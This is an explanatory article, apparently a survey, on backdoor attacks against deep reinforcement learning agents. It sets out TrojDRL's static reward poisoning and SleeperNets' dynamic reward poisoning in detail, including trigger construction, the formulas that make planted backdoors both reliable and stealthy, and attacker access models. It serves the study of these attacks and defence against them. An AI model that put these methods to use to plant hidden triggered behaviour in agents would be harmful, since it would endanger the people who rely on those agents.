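# Backdoor attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents

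## What is a backdoor in a reinforcement learning agent?

Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions that maximise reward over time. A backdoor, or trojan, in a DRL agent is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the agent observes a chosen trigger. Without the trigger, the agent drives a simulated car or plays a video game about as well as one with no backdoor, so ordinary testing gives its owner little reason for suspicion.

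The attacker plants the backdoor, and the victim trains or uses the agent. The attacker needs some influence over the training, which can arise in ordinary ways. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) considered a client who outsources training to a service provider, and a client who trains the agent alone but in an environment that somebody else has built or tampered with. It was among the first demonstrations of a backdoor in a DRL agent, two years after Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg used their BadNets attack to plant backdoors in image classifiers.

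### How an agent learns from reward

Researchers model the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) writes as $(S, A, R, T, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. The reward function $R$ assigns a number to each step, the transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At time step $t$, the agent receives a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and collects a reward $r_t$, and the environment moves to $s_{t+1}$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The record of one step is a transition. A run from start to finish is an episode, and its record is a trajectory.

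Strictly, a state is a complete description of the world, and an observation is the part of it that reaches the agent. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a primer for newcomers, notes that researchers write $s$ for both. The distinction matters here because most attackers change only the observation, for example by adding a patch of odd pixels to a car's camera image without moving the car.

The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. In DRL the policy comes out of a neural network. Training aims to raise the expected return, the sum of rewards from the current step onward, with later rewards counting for less:

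$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which $\gamma = 0.99$ and the only reward is a 1 at the goal. An agent that reaches the goal in 15 steps has a discounted return of $0.99^{15} = 0.86$. Taking 17 steps lowers the return slightly, to $0.99^{17} = 0.84$. At $\gamma = 0$, the agent would maximize only its next reward.

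Three further quantities describe how good a state or action is. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ for an agent that follows policy $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage is the difference, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. Suppose a car nears a junction, where braking has a Q-value of 8, accelerating has one of 2, and the policy does each half the time. The value of the state is then 5, and the advantages are +3 for braking and −3 for accelerating. Many training algorithms raise the probability of actions with positive advantage and lower the probability of the rest, so an attacker who wants the agent to take a particular action after a trigger has to make that action appear to have a positive advantage when the trigger is present.

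The Bellman equation ties these quantities together across time:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma V^\pi(s')\,\right]$$

An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and much of the difficulty of planting a backdoor comes from the value of the next state.

Three algorithms appear often in the attack literature. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns the Q-function and picks the action with the highest estimate. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia et al., 2016) introduced asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), which trains a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic) using many copies of the agent that explore in parallel. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017)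 introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also learns a policy and a value estimate, and clips its objective to remove the incentive for large policy changes in one update.

Deep reinforcement learning algorithms store experience in different ways before learning from it. DQN keeps past transitions in a replay buffer (a million recent frames in the original experiments) and learns from random samples of them. A3C has no replay buffer and updates from the last few steps. PPO fills a rollout buffer with transitions from its current policy and learns from that batch. It then collects a new batch for the next iteration (*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, 2024). An attacker can tamper with this stored experience as well as with the environment. *Angel or Demon* (2026) distinguishes attacks that insert the trigger into the environment and adjust the reward as the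 agent acts from attacks that edit stored transitions. This is roughly the division between inner-loop and outer-loop attacks.

### The trigger

For image inputs, Kiourti and colleagues built the triggered state $\tilde{s}$ from the clean state $s$ with a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$:

$$\tilde{s} = (1 - m) \odot s + m \odot \Delta$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The pattern replaces the original pixel where the mask is 1 and leaves it unchanged where the mask is 0. In their experiments, the mask was 1 only on a 3-by-3 patch in the upper left corner of the latest video frame, and the pattern was a single shade visible against the background. On the 84-by-84-pixel frames that DQN takes as input, a patch of that size would cover nine of 7,056 pixels. The formula is still in use, though conventions vary. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a paper on defences, reverses the mask,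 so that 1 keeps the original entry.

A trigger does not have to be added to an image. In a simulated driving task, Rathbun and colleagues set four of the agent's 16 lidar readings (distances to nearby objects) to 1, as if objects stood in front, behind, to the left and to the right. The task contained only one object of the kind these readings detect, so the agent could never get all four readings naturally. Their more general notation uses a trigger function $\delta$, which takes any clean state $s$ and returns the poisoned state $\delta(s)$, the same state with the trigger added. Their proofs assume that poisoned states never occur naturally, since the task's own rewards would otherwise conflict with the planted ones, but they note that in practice it is enough for such states to be rare. Some triggers span several time steps, so a mask on a single observation cannot describe them.

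### The attacker's two objectives

Let $M$ be the victim's intended task and $M'$ the corrupted version on which the agent trains. Let $\pi$ be the policy that clean training on $M$ would produce, and $\pi^+$ the policy that training on $M'$ produces. The target action $a^+$ is the action the attacker wants the agent to take after the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues state the two objectives as follows.

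$$\text{Attack success:}\quad \max_{M'} \; \mathbb{E}_{s,\,\pi^+}\left[\pi^+(a^+ \mid \delta(s))\right]$$

$$\text{Attack stealth:}\quad \min_{M'} \; \mathbb{E}_{s,\,\pi^+,\,\pi}\left[\,\left|V^{M}_{\pi^+}(s) - V^{M}_{\pi}(s)\right|\,\right]$$

The first is met when the agent has a high probability of taking the target action in poisoned states, averaged over the states of the task. The second is met when the poisoned agent has as high an expected return on the intended task as a clean one. Results for both the poisoned and clean policies are averaged over training runs, because training is random and two runs on the same task produce different agents.

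The success objective must change when actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, because an agent will almost never output the exact target value. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore minimise the expected distance between the agent's action and the target, measured as the largest difference in any single component of the action.

*UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition of stealth, which requires the poisoned and clean policies to choose nearly the same actions in trigger-free states. It measures the difference between their action probabilities. A poisoned policy can pass the value test but fail this action test. For example, if it overtakes on the left where the clean policy overtakes on the right, the two may score equally well, and a victim who checks only the score would accept either.

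Kiourti and colleagues defined the attacker's goal as making the agent's reward fall as far as possible once the trigger appeared. But a target action need not be that harmful. In a bitcoin-trading task, Rathbun and colleagues chose a full bet against the currency as the target action, and noted that the agent could reverse the position the next day, so it risked only one day's price change.

### What separates it from a backdoor in a classifier

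To plant a backdoor in an image classifier, an attacker adds a pattern to a small share of the training images and gives those images a false label. The network learns to associate the pattern with the false label directly, because each training image is paired with a label.

A DRL agent has no labels to falsify, so an attacker targets its transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and a reward. Ma and colleagues contrast this with attacks on classifiers, which target pairs of sample and label. The attacker usually places the trigger in an observation, then raises the recorded reward if the agent took the target action and lowers it if it did not. This works only if the agent tries the target action often enough to learn that it is rewarded. An agent with only a few possible actions will do so by chance, but one with continuous actions may hardly ever take the target action. *Angel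 or Demon* notes that altering the recorded action as well can then strengthen the attack.

The attacker's reward for the target action must also outweigh the future rewards the agent gives up by taking it. Suppose a car has just observed the trigger. Swerving off the road, the target action, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while driving on gives −1 immediately and then 1 at every later step, forever. With $\gamma = 0.99$, those later rewards add up to 99, so driving on is worth 98 and swerving is worth 1. The agent will learn to ignore the trigger because that is optimal under these rewards. A much larger reward for swerving would reverse the comparison, but through the Bellman equation it would also raise the value of the states that lead up to the trigger. The agent may then change its ordinary driving to collect that reward more often, which would make the attack less stealthy.

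The training data also change as the agent's behaviour changes. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues pointed this out in the DQN paper, and added that supervised learning fixes its targets before training begins, whereas the targets in Q-learning depend on the network's current weights. They also noted that a reward can arrive thousands of time steps after the action that earned it. For an attacker, this means that the reward an agent loses by obeying the trigger changes during training. A driving agent that still crashes within seconds loses little future reward by swerving, but it loses much more once it has learned to drive well.

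Attackers usually plant a backdoor by altering the agent's rewards, but Rathbun, Lin and colleagues have since shown that an attacker can instead change what happens after the agent acts, leaving the rewards unaltered.

### Neighbouring attacks

An attacker plants a backdoor in an agent during training, and afterwards the same trigger works on every observation. Adversarial examples, by contrast, are small changes to an input that cause a trained network to make mistakes. The attacker doesn't interfere with training, but uses access to the trained agent to compute a perturbation that pushes it towards a bad action. Rathbun and colleagues note that this requires heavy computation while the agent is running, and that the noise computed for one observation often fails on the next.

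Kiourti and colleagues distinguished backdoors from adversarial examples by showing the trigger to a cleanly trained agent. With a backdoor trigger, that agent's performance should hardly change. If it collapses, the trigger is exploiting a weakness the agent already had. For the same reason, Rathbun and colleagues added a separate yes-or-no input as the trigger in the bitcoin task and left the market data unchanged. If they had altered a price, betting against bitcoin might have been the correct response to the false price, and the attack would have been closer to an adversarial example.

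In two-player games, backdoor attacks can be confused with adversarial policies, the name Gleave and colleagues (2019) gave to opponents that learn to beat a clean agent by moving in ways it handles badly. In a backdoor attack, the opponent plays a particular sequence of moves to activate a backdoor that somebody planted earlier. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) classes this kind of trigger as sequential, in contrast to an instant trigger such as a pixel patch. The two attacks look alike to someone watching the game, but an adversarial policy could still win against a clean agent, whereas the trigger sequence would have no special effect on one.

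Other attackers poison the training to replace the whole policy. They alter rewards or actions until the agent learns to behave as they want in every situation, without a trigger. Rathbun and colleagues named these policy replacement attacks because earlier papers had simply called them poisoning. The attacker doesn't need anything in the agent's surroundings to set off the behaviour at deployment, but can't switch it off either, and a victim who tests the agent has a fair chance of seeing it.

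### One action or a whole way of behaving

An action-level backdoor ties a trigger to one action at one time step, while a policy-level backdoor ties it to a different way of behaving over many steps. Ma and colleagues illustrate both with a self-driving car. With an action-level backdoor, the attacker shows the trigger at a critical moment and the car turns sharply, perhaps into other traffic. With a policy-level backdoor, the trigger changes the car's destination from a school to a hospital, and the car finds its own route there.

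Yu and colleagues use a formal definition that covers both. Under this definition, a backdoored policy behaves like a clean policy on ordinary inputs and like some target policy on triggered ones. If the target policy is "always turn right", the backdoor is action-level.

Ma and colleagues consider action-level backdoors the greater threat because the attacker can start and stop them at will and change plans without retraining the agent. For example, a series of well-timed triggers could steer the car to a supermarket instead. Ma and colleagues also argue that policy-level backdoors generally need a network with memory and more control over the victim's training. Their argument has some merit, but they give too little weight to how hard action-level backdoors can be to use. To steer a car turn by turn, the attacker must repeatedly get the trigger in front of its sensors at the right moments.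 An attacker who can do that only once would do better with a backdoor that stays active after a single trigger.

### How researchers measure an attack

The attack success rate is the share of triggered observations in which the agent takes the target action. Rathbun and colleagues run a clean episode, add the trigger to each of its observations, and record the probability that the agent takes the target action. The attacker aims for a rate near 100%. Lower rates need to be compared with those of an agent without a backdoor, which would already score 25% if it chose evenly among four actions. Kiourti and colleagues made this comparison by counting how often a normally trained agent took the target action.

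The procedure checks separate moments, so it doesn't measure how much harm follows when the agent responds to the trigger for several steps in a row. Kiourti and colleagues also measured this, using the time to failure. They started from a random state of an Atari game, kept the trigger on screen, and counted the steps until the agent lost a life.

The benign return is the total reward that a backdoored agent earns on its intended task when no trigger is present. Papers often report it as a fraction of an unpoisoned agent's return, so that results can be compared across tasks such as driving and trading. Neither the benign return nor the attack success rate means much alone, because an unattacked agent has a perfect benign return, and an agent that always turns right has a perfect success rate when turning right is the attacker's goal.

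The poisoning rate is the share of training time steps in which the attacker places the trigger. A lower rate is harder to notice. In TrojDRL's targeted attacks, poisoning 20,000 of 80 million states, or 0.025%, could be enough. Some papers instead report a poisoning budget, which is an upper limit on the rate. The actual rate can be far lower, for instance when the attacker stops poisoning whenever the success rate is 100%, so a budget in one paper is not directly comparable to a measured rate in another.

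## How did TrojDRL plant a trojan through states, actions and rewards?

Kiourti and colleagues posted TrojDRL on 1 March 2019 and published a revised version at a conference in 2020. They trained agents to play Atari games, and at one in every 4,000 training steps they put a small grey patch on the screen image and falsified the reward. The trained agents played normally until the patch appeared. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, an agent that saw the patch lost a life after about 30 steps on average.

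Three days before TrojDRL first appeared, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) had described a backdoor in a reinforcement learning agent with a memory, in *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*. Both groups claimed to be first. In the 2020 version of TrojDRL, Kiourti and colleagues cited the earlier work and claimed only the first demonstration on A3C.

### Two attackers and two aims

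The strong attacker is someone the victim hired to run the training, such as a cloud provider. This attacker can change the agent's observations, actions and rewards. The weak attacker tampers with the environment, for instance by hacking a simulator, while the victim runs the training. This attacker can change the agent's observations and rewards but not its actions.

Kiourti and colleagues allowed neither attacker to change the network's architecture or the learning algorithm. A dishonest trainer could do both, or simply edit the finished network's weights, so their "strong" attacker is weaker than a real one might be. But because of this restriction, their results show that a standard algorithm can learn a backdoor from corrupted experience.

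In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular action whenever the trigger appears. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants the agent to play badly and doesn't care how. The versions differ in what happens at a poisoned step:

| Version | Action in a poisoned state | False reward |
|---|---|---|
| Strong targeted | The attacker forces the target action half the time and some other action the other half | +1 for the target action, −1 for any other |
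| Weak targeted | The agent chooses | +1 for the target action, −1 for any other |
| Untargeted | The attacker picks an action at random | +1 for every action |

Picking a random action requires control over the agent's actions, which only the strong attacker has. Kiourti and colleagues also list an untargeted attack for the weak attacker, but they describe only the random-action version and report a single set of untargeted results.

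### What happens at a poisoned step

Kiourti and colleagues trained the victim with the public code for parallel advantage actor-critic, a relative of A3C. Clemente, Castejón and Chandra (2017), in *Efficient Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed the algorithm to run many copies of a game in step, with a single network picking the actions for all of them. In their own experiments, Clemente and colleagues ran 32 copies and updated the network on a batch of 160 transitions after every five steps.

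For each transition, the algorithm estimates the advantage of the action that the agent took:

$$\hat{A}_t = \hat{R}_t - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{R}_t = r_t + \gamma \hat{R}_{t+1}$$

Here $\hat{R}_t$ is the reward the agent collected over the rest of the five steps plus the critic's estimate of the reward after that, with later rewards discounted. $V(s_t)$ is the critic's estimate of the discounted reward the agent would collect from the current state. The actor then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, while the critic adjusts its estimate towards $\hat{R}_t$.

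Suppose a strong attacker wants the agent to move right. The game produces a frame, and the attacker adds the patch before the network receives it. The network picks an action, say "left", and the attacker replaces it with "right". The game moves the agent right and returns a reward, which the attacker replaces with +1. The attacker changes nothing else, and the algorithm learns from this transition as it would from any other. At the next poisoned step, about 4,000 states later, the attacker forces an action other than "right" and sets the reward to −1.

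### Why half of the forced actions are wrong

Forcing the target action every time and always rewarding it with +1 would fail because of how the advantage is calculated. If we ignore later rewards, the critic's estimate for a poisoned state settles at the average reward the agent collects there. When that reward is always +1, the estimate also becomes +1, and the advantage of the target action is 1 − 1 = 0. The critic learns that the patch predicts a good reward, but training pushes the actor toward the target action only briefly, before the critic's estimate reaches +1. Kiourti and colleagues similarly note that if a poisoned state has a high value, every action in it looks like a good decision.

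When the attacker forces other actions half the time and sets their reward to −1, the average reward falls to 0. The target action then has an advantage of +1, and every other action has an advantage of −1.

The weak attacker can't force anything, but the agent's own mistakes serve the same purpose. Let $p$ be the share of poisoned states in which the agent takes the target action. Still ignoring later rewards, the value of a poisoned state is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, and the advantages are

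$$A(\text{target}) = 1 - (2p-1) = 2(1-p), \qquad A(\text{other}) = -1 - (2p-1) = -2p$$

An untrained agent that chooses evenly among four actions has $p = 0.25$, which gives an advantage of +1.5 for the target action and −0.5 for the others. As the agent learns to take the target action, $p$ rises, the target action's advantage shrinks towards 0, and the advantage of the others falls towards −2. Kiourti and colleagues note that the attacker doesn't need to remove the trigger when the agent picks the wrong action, because the attack needs those examples with a reward of −1.

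They also tried the attack in Breakout without the −1 rewards for other actions, and it failed.

The untargeted attack deliberately uses the same effect. Every action in a poisoned state earns +1, so the reward favors none of them, and the trained agent acts almost at random when it sees the patch. Kiourti and colleagues attribute this to the high reward making the average action look good. The training objective from Clemente and colleagues may also contribute, because it includes a small bonus for spreading probability over many actions, which they added to encourage exploration. In clean states the game's rewards work against this bonus, but little would work against it in poisoned states, where all actions earn the same.

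### Does forcing the action help?

Later authors disagree about this. In the SleeperNets paper, Rathbun and colleagues called forced actions unnecessary and easier to detect, and they compared their own attack with the weak version of TrojDRL. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) used a small counterexample to show that forcing the target action changes only what the agent tries during training, not the action's value. The formulas above are consistent with this, since the gap between the two advantages is 2 for any value of $p$.

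For tasks with continuous actions, Ma and colleagues take the opposite view and call action tampering crucial. The agent almost never takes the target action by chance in these tasks, so $p$ is close to 0. Nearly every action in a poisoned state earns −1, the critic learns to predict −1, and the advantages again shrink to almost 0. Their attacker rewrites the action in the stored transition, while a TrojDRL attacker overrides it during play, both for the same purpose.

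Both views can be right. Forcing an action can't make it valuable, but it can ensure that the agent discovers a reward it would otherwise have missed. In Atari games the agent has few actions and finds the target action by itself, so the strong attacker should gain little from being able to force actions, which is roughly what Kiourti and colleagues found.

### Results in Atari games

Kiourti and colleagues reported results for five games. They placed the patch in a part of the screen that plays no role in the game. In the targeted attacks, poisoning 20,000 of the 80 million training states (0.025%) was enough to make the agents take the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was present. The untargeted attacks needed between 80,000 and 320,000 poisoned states, depending on the game.

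The success rate doesn't measure how much damage the backdoor does, so Kiourti and colleagues also measured the time to failure, the number of consecutive steps the trigger must be present before the agent loses a life. A low number means the attacker needs to show the trigger only briefly.

In Breakout, the backdoored agents failed after an average of 24 steps under the strong targeted attack, 27 under the weak one and 32 under the untargeted one. A normally trained agent, which the trigger did not affect, lasted 822 steps. If each step covers four video frames, the setting that Clemente and colleagues used, and the game runs at 60 frames per second, the backdoored agents lasted about two seconds and the normal agent about 55. Without the patch, the backdoored agents played at a state-of-the-art level.

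Kiourti and colleagues point out that the ball takes about 20 steps to leave the paddle and come back. The agents were therefore missing the ball at roughly the first opportunity, and no attack could do much better in this game.

The results for all five games were as follows:

| Game | Strong targeted | Weak targeted | Untargeted | Normal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 24 | 27 | 32 | 822 |
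| Q*bert | 34 | 35 | 68 | 570 |
| Seaquest | 33 | 40 | 124 | 274 |
| Space Invaders | 75 | 140 | 102 | 221 |
| Crazy Climber | 423 | 483 | 446 | 664 |

*Average time to failure, in steps.*

The attack looks more effective in Breakout than in Space Invaders or Crazy Climber. In Space Invaders, the weak attack lowered the average only from 221 steps to 140, and individual runs varied widely, with standard deviations of 257 and 93. In Crazy Climber, where the player climbs a building, the differences between the averages are smaller than the standard deviations, which range from 384 to 480, so it is hard to tell from this measure alone whether the attack worked.

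Kiourti and colleagues also recorded how many points the agent gained before it failed. In Crazy Climber, the normal agent gained 13,870 points on average, while the agents with a triggered backdoor gained none, even though they stayed alive for hundreds of steps. They seem to have stopped making progress. Time to failure is therefore a poor measure in games where an agent can survive by doing nothing useful, though it is a good one where a single mistake is fatal.

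The strong attack beat the weak one in every game, but by only one step in Q*bert, three in Breakout and seven in Seaquest. The gap was 65 steps in Space Invaders and 60 in Crazy Climber, but the runs in those games varied so much that both gaps may be due to chance. So training the agent in-house gives little protection if somebody else controls the simulator.

### When the poisoning happens

Kiourti and colleagues spread the poisoned states evenly across training. When they instead used all 20,000 in one block in Breakout, the attack failed, whether the block came at the beginning, middle or end of training. They concluded that timing is central to the attack, but they didn't explain why.

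Forgetting could explain the early failure, since the network had nearly 80 million more states in which to overwrite what it had learned, but it can't explain the failure at the end. The number of updates is a better explanation. With batches of 160, a block of 20,000 states fills only 125 batches, so the network would adjust its weights just 125 times in response to the trigger. The same states spread evenly over training would fall into about 20,000 different batches. A solid block also contains no clean frames from which the network could learn that the patch makes a difference.

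Poisoning more states didn't help either. With a million poisoned states, or 1.25% of the total, the agent failed to learn Breakout at all. Part of the reason may be that the advantage estimate adds up rewards over several steps, so a false reward also distorts the estimates for the clean states just before it. At one poisoned state in 4,000 this hardly matters, but at one in 80 it affects a noticeable share of the training data.

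These experiments also show that the attack needed a suitable rate and schedule, both fixed in advance, so it was less automatic than the 0.025% figure suggests. Kiourti and colleagues left attacks that adapt to the agent's progress for future work.

### What the experiments left open

Kiourti and colleagues gave an intuitive argument for rewards of +1 and −1 and showed that these worked in a few games, but they didn't prove that fixed rewards are enough in general. In the SleeperNets paper, Rathbun and colleagues criticized this whole line of attacks for lacking "any formal analysis or justification". Kiourti and colleagues also tested only Atari games and agents that used one learning algorithm. None of the agents had continuous actions, which the researchers named as a next step.

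The gap in the argument is the assumption made above, that later rewards can be ignored. With later rewards included, the target action is better than another action only if

$$2 > \gamma\left(V(s'_{\text{other}}) - V(s'_{\text{target}})\right)$$

The 2 is the difference between the false rewards of +1 and −1. The right-hand side is the future reward that the agent loses by obeying the trigger. For the swerving car described earlier, that loss was 99, so rewards of +1 and −1 would have been too small to teach the car to obey the trigger.

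Obeying the trigger does an agent little harm in Breakout. Rathbun and colleagues found the game "the easiest environment to poison by far", probably because a player can often stand still for several steps without any consequence. This is consistent with the agents' rapid failures in testing, where the trigger stayed on screen until the agent lost a life. During training, the trigger appeared for only one step at a time, so the agent made one wrong move, from which it could usually recover.

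When Rathbun and colleagues ran the weak attack on agents trained with PPO, it succeeded 98.5% of the time in Breakout with rewards of ±1, but only 57.2% of the time in a simulated motorway merge, even with rewards of ±40. In the merging task, moving right at the wrong moment can cause a crash. The size of the reward can't be the only problem there, because a whole episode is worth only about 15 points.

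## Why can a fixed reward fail, and what does SleeperNets do instead?

In the SleeperNets paper, Rathbun and colleagues proved that no fixed pair of false rewards works on every task, however large the attacker makes them. They call TrojDRL's method static reward poisoning because its false rewards, $+c$ for obeying the trigger and $-c$ for disobeying it, stay the same throughout training. Their own attack, SleeperNets, instead calculates each false reward from what the agent can expect to earn afterwards. They call this dynamic reward poisoning.

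### A task where a larger bonus doesn't help

The proof uses two toy tasks with a few states each. In the survival task, the agent begins in a state called Start. The target action ends the episode, and the other action leads to a state called Survive, where the agent can stay forever. All the natural rewards are 0, so the agent collects only the attacker's false rewards.

Suppose the agent sees the trigger in Start. If it takes the target action, it earns $c$ and the episode is over. If it takes the other action, it loses $c$ but lives on, and whenever the trigger appears in Survive it can take the target action safely for another $c$. If the trigger appeared at every later step, the two returns would be

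$$Q(\text{target}) = c, \qquad Q(\text{other}) = -c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = -c + \frac{\gamma c}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the target action has a return of $c$ and the other action $8c$, so the agent learns to take the other action when the trigger appears in Start. Raising $c$ doesn't change this preference, because it multiplies both returns by the same factor.

Disobeying is better whenever $\gamma$ is above 2/3. Rathbun and colleagues put the threshold at 1/2 because their formula leaves the first later reward undiscounted, but the conclusion is the same. Their assumption that the trigger appears at every later step matters more. If it appears at only a share $\beta$ of the steps, disobeying is better when

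$$\frac{\beta\gamma}{1-\gamma} > 2$$

For any $\beta$ above 0, some $\gamma$ close enough to 1 satisfies this, so the proof still holds. But at the common setting of $\gamma = 0.99$, the problem arises only if the attacker poisons more than 2% of the steps, and most attackers poison far fewer. In practice, the task's own rewards are probably the bigger obstacle, as they were for the swerving car. A larger $c$ helps against those rewards, but it has a drawback.

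### A task where the bonus spoils normal behaviour

The other toy task has two routes from Start to Finish. The fast route passes through two states and the slow route through three. The last step of either route earns a natural reward, which Rathbun and colleagues set equal to $c$. Without an attacker, the fast route is better because the reward arrives one step sooner.

Now the attacker places the trigger in a share $\beta$ of the observations. Along both routes, the target action leads to the same next state as the other action, so an agent that has learned the backdoor obeys it and collects $c$ at no cost. From a clean Start, the routes are then worth

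$$Q(\text{fast}) = \gamma\beta c + \gamma^2 c, \qquad Q(\text{slow}) = \gamma\beta c + \gamma^2\beta c + \gamma^3 c$$

The slow route gives the agent one more chance of a bonus, and is the better choice when $\gamma > 1 - \beta$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\beta = 5\%$ and $c = 1$, the slow route is worth 1.07 and the fast route 1.03. The agent therefore takes the slow route even when it sees no trigger, so the attack is not stealthy.

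An attacker who knew this task could fix the problem by lowering $c$, since the natural reward would not change. The proof shows only that no single choice of $c$ and $\beta$ works for every task. An attacker may still be able to tune them for one victim, and Kiourti and colleagues found values that worked in Atari games. But $c$ must be large enough to outweigh future rewards and small enough not to change the agent's normal behaviour, and in some tasks few or no values may meet both conditions.

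### Cancelling the future

With dynamic reward poisoning, the attacker removes the future from the agent's calculation. In a poisoned state, the false reward is

$$R' = \mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s')$$

The first term is 1 if the agent took the target action and 0 otherwise. The second is the discounted value of the next state. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$ and the next state has a value of 9, so that its discounted value is 8.1:

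| Action | False reward | Discounted value of next state | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 − 8.1 = −7.1 | 8.1 | 1 |
| Any other | 0 − 8.1 = −8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |

The agent learns from the return, where the value of the next state adds back the 8.1 that was subtracted from the reward. The return therefore depends only on whether the agent took the target action, even though both rewards look like heavy penalties.

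The method also works when the two actions lead to different next states, as they usually do. In the swerving car example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, driving on was worth 98 under the fixed rewards and swerving was worth 1. Under dynamic poisoning, the attacker sets the reward for driving on to −99, which cancels the 99 that the car will earn later and leaves a return of 0. Swerving ends the episode, so there is no future reward to cancel and its return stays at 1. The car now does better by swerving, even though it loses as much future reward by crashing as before.

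If the agent takes the target action with probability $p$ in a poisoned state, the value of that state is $p$. The target action has an advantage of $1 - p$ and every other action has an advantage of $-p$, so the gap is always 1, whatever the task. Under static poisoning, the gap could be negative if taking the target action lost the agent enough future reward.

### Repairing the step before

This creates a new problem for the action taken one step earlier. A poisoned state is now worth at most 1, while the same state without the trigger may be worth 9. If a good action happened to lead to a poisoned state, the agent would learn to undervalue that action.

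Suppose the action earned a natural reward of 1. Without the trigger, its return is $1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.1$. With the trigger, and an agent that always obeys it, the return drops to $1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$. The agent couldn't learn to avoid triggers, since the attacker places them at random. But it would become slightly short-sighted, because most of its future return would seem to disappear at a share $\beta$ of the steps.

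Rathbun and colleagues therefore also change the reward just before the poisoned state. The attacker subtracts the discounted value of the poisoned state and adds the discounted value that the state would have had without the trigger:

$$R' = R - \gamma V(\delta(s')) + \gamma V(s')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state without the trigger. In the example, the reward becomes $1 - 0.9 + 8.1 = 8.2$. Adding the poisoned state's discounted value of 0.9 brings the return back to 9.1, the same as without the attack. Rewards for steps between two clean states do not change.

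### What the theorems guarantee

Rathbun and colleagues prove a theorem for each of the attacker's objectives. For attack success, they show that a policy is optimal in the poisoned states of the corrupted task if and only if it takes the target action with probability 1 in all of them. This follows because the value of a poisoned state is $p$, the policy's probability of taking the target action there, and so can't exceed 1.

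For stealth, a policy is optimal in the clean states of the corrupted task if and only if it is optimal in the original task. The SleeperNets paper proves this by showing that every policy, good or bad, has the same value in a clean state of either task. With the repaired rewards, the difference between the two values at any clean state equals $\gamma$ times the average difference at the clean states that can follow it. The largest difference, in absolute value, is therefore at most $\gamma$ times itself, so it must be 0 because $\gamma$ is below 1.

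So an attacker no longer has to trade success against stealth, at least on paper. The theorems rest on these assumptions:

- Poisoned states never occur in normal play.
- The trigger function is invertible, meaning that each poisoned state comes from exactly one clean state. A patch on a screen can break this rule, because two frames that differ only underneath the patch become identical. Rathbun and colleagues say this does no harm in practice, since the attacker always has the clean state first and never needs to recover it.
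- The victim's algorithm converges to an optimal policy. The theorems describe the best policy for the corrupted task, and the agent has to find it.

The convergence assumption is the weakest of the three for deep networks, which train for a limited time and often don't reach the optimum. The network also uses the same weights for clean and poisoned states, so a large false reward in one can disturb what it has learned about the other. Rathbun and colleagues claim a guarantee only "in the limit".

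The attacker would also need to know the exact value of every state under the agent's current policy, which changes throughout training. To estimate these values, Rathbun and colleagues moved the attack to a different point in training.

### Why the attacker waits for the episode to end

An inner-loop attacker, such as the one in TrojDRL, works while the agent interacts with its environment. At each step, the attacker sees the new state and must immediately decide whether to add the trigger, then watches the agent act and sets the reward. Ma and colleagues compare this attacker to a man in the middle, because it sits between the agent and its environment.

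An outer-loop attacker lets the agent finish an episode and then edits the record before the agent learns from it. With DQN, the edited record goes into the replay buffer, and with PPO it goes straight into the next policy update.

What the finished episode adds is knowledge of what happened next. An inner-loop attacker who wants to subtract the value of the next state has to guess it. An outer-loop attacker can add up the rewards that the agent went on to collect:

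$$\hat{V}(s_{t+1}) = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

An estimate from a single episode can be well off because the episode may be lucky or unlucky, but the errors average out over many episodes. The attacker can also go back and correct the reward before the poisoned state. An inner-loop attacker can't do this, because it has already passed that reward to the agent by the time the trigger appears.

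The agent's behaviour during training differs as well. In an inner-loop attack, the agent sees the trigger and reacts to it. As the backdoor takes hold, a driving agent starts to crash on the training track, and the victim may notice the agent's scores falling. In SleeperNets, the attacker inserts the trigger into the record after the agent has acted, so the agent never sees it while driving. The drawback is that the record contains the target action only where the agent chose it without seeing the trigger, and a well-trained agent may seldom do so.

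Rathbun and colleagues argue that outer-loop attacks need no more access than inner-loop ones, because either attacker must have broken into the training system. This is fair if the attacker has taken over the victim's server, but not for TrojDRL's weak attacker, who only tampers with a simulator and never touches the stored episodes. In their 2026 paper on untrusted simulators, Rathbun and colleagues class a malicious simulator as an inner-loop attacker and describe outer-loop attacks as having direct access to the agent's training data, and SleeperNets gets much of its power from that access.

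### The experiments

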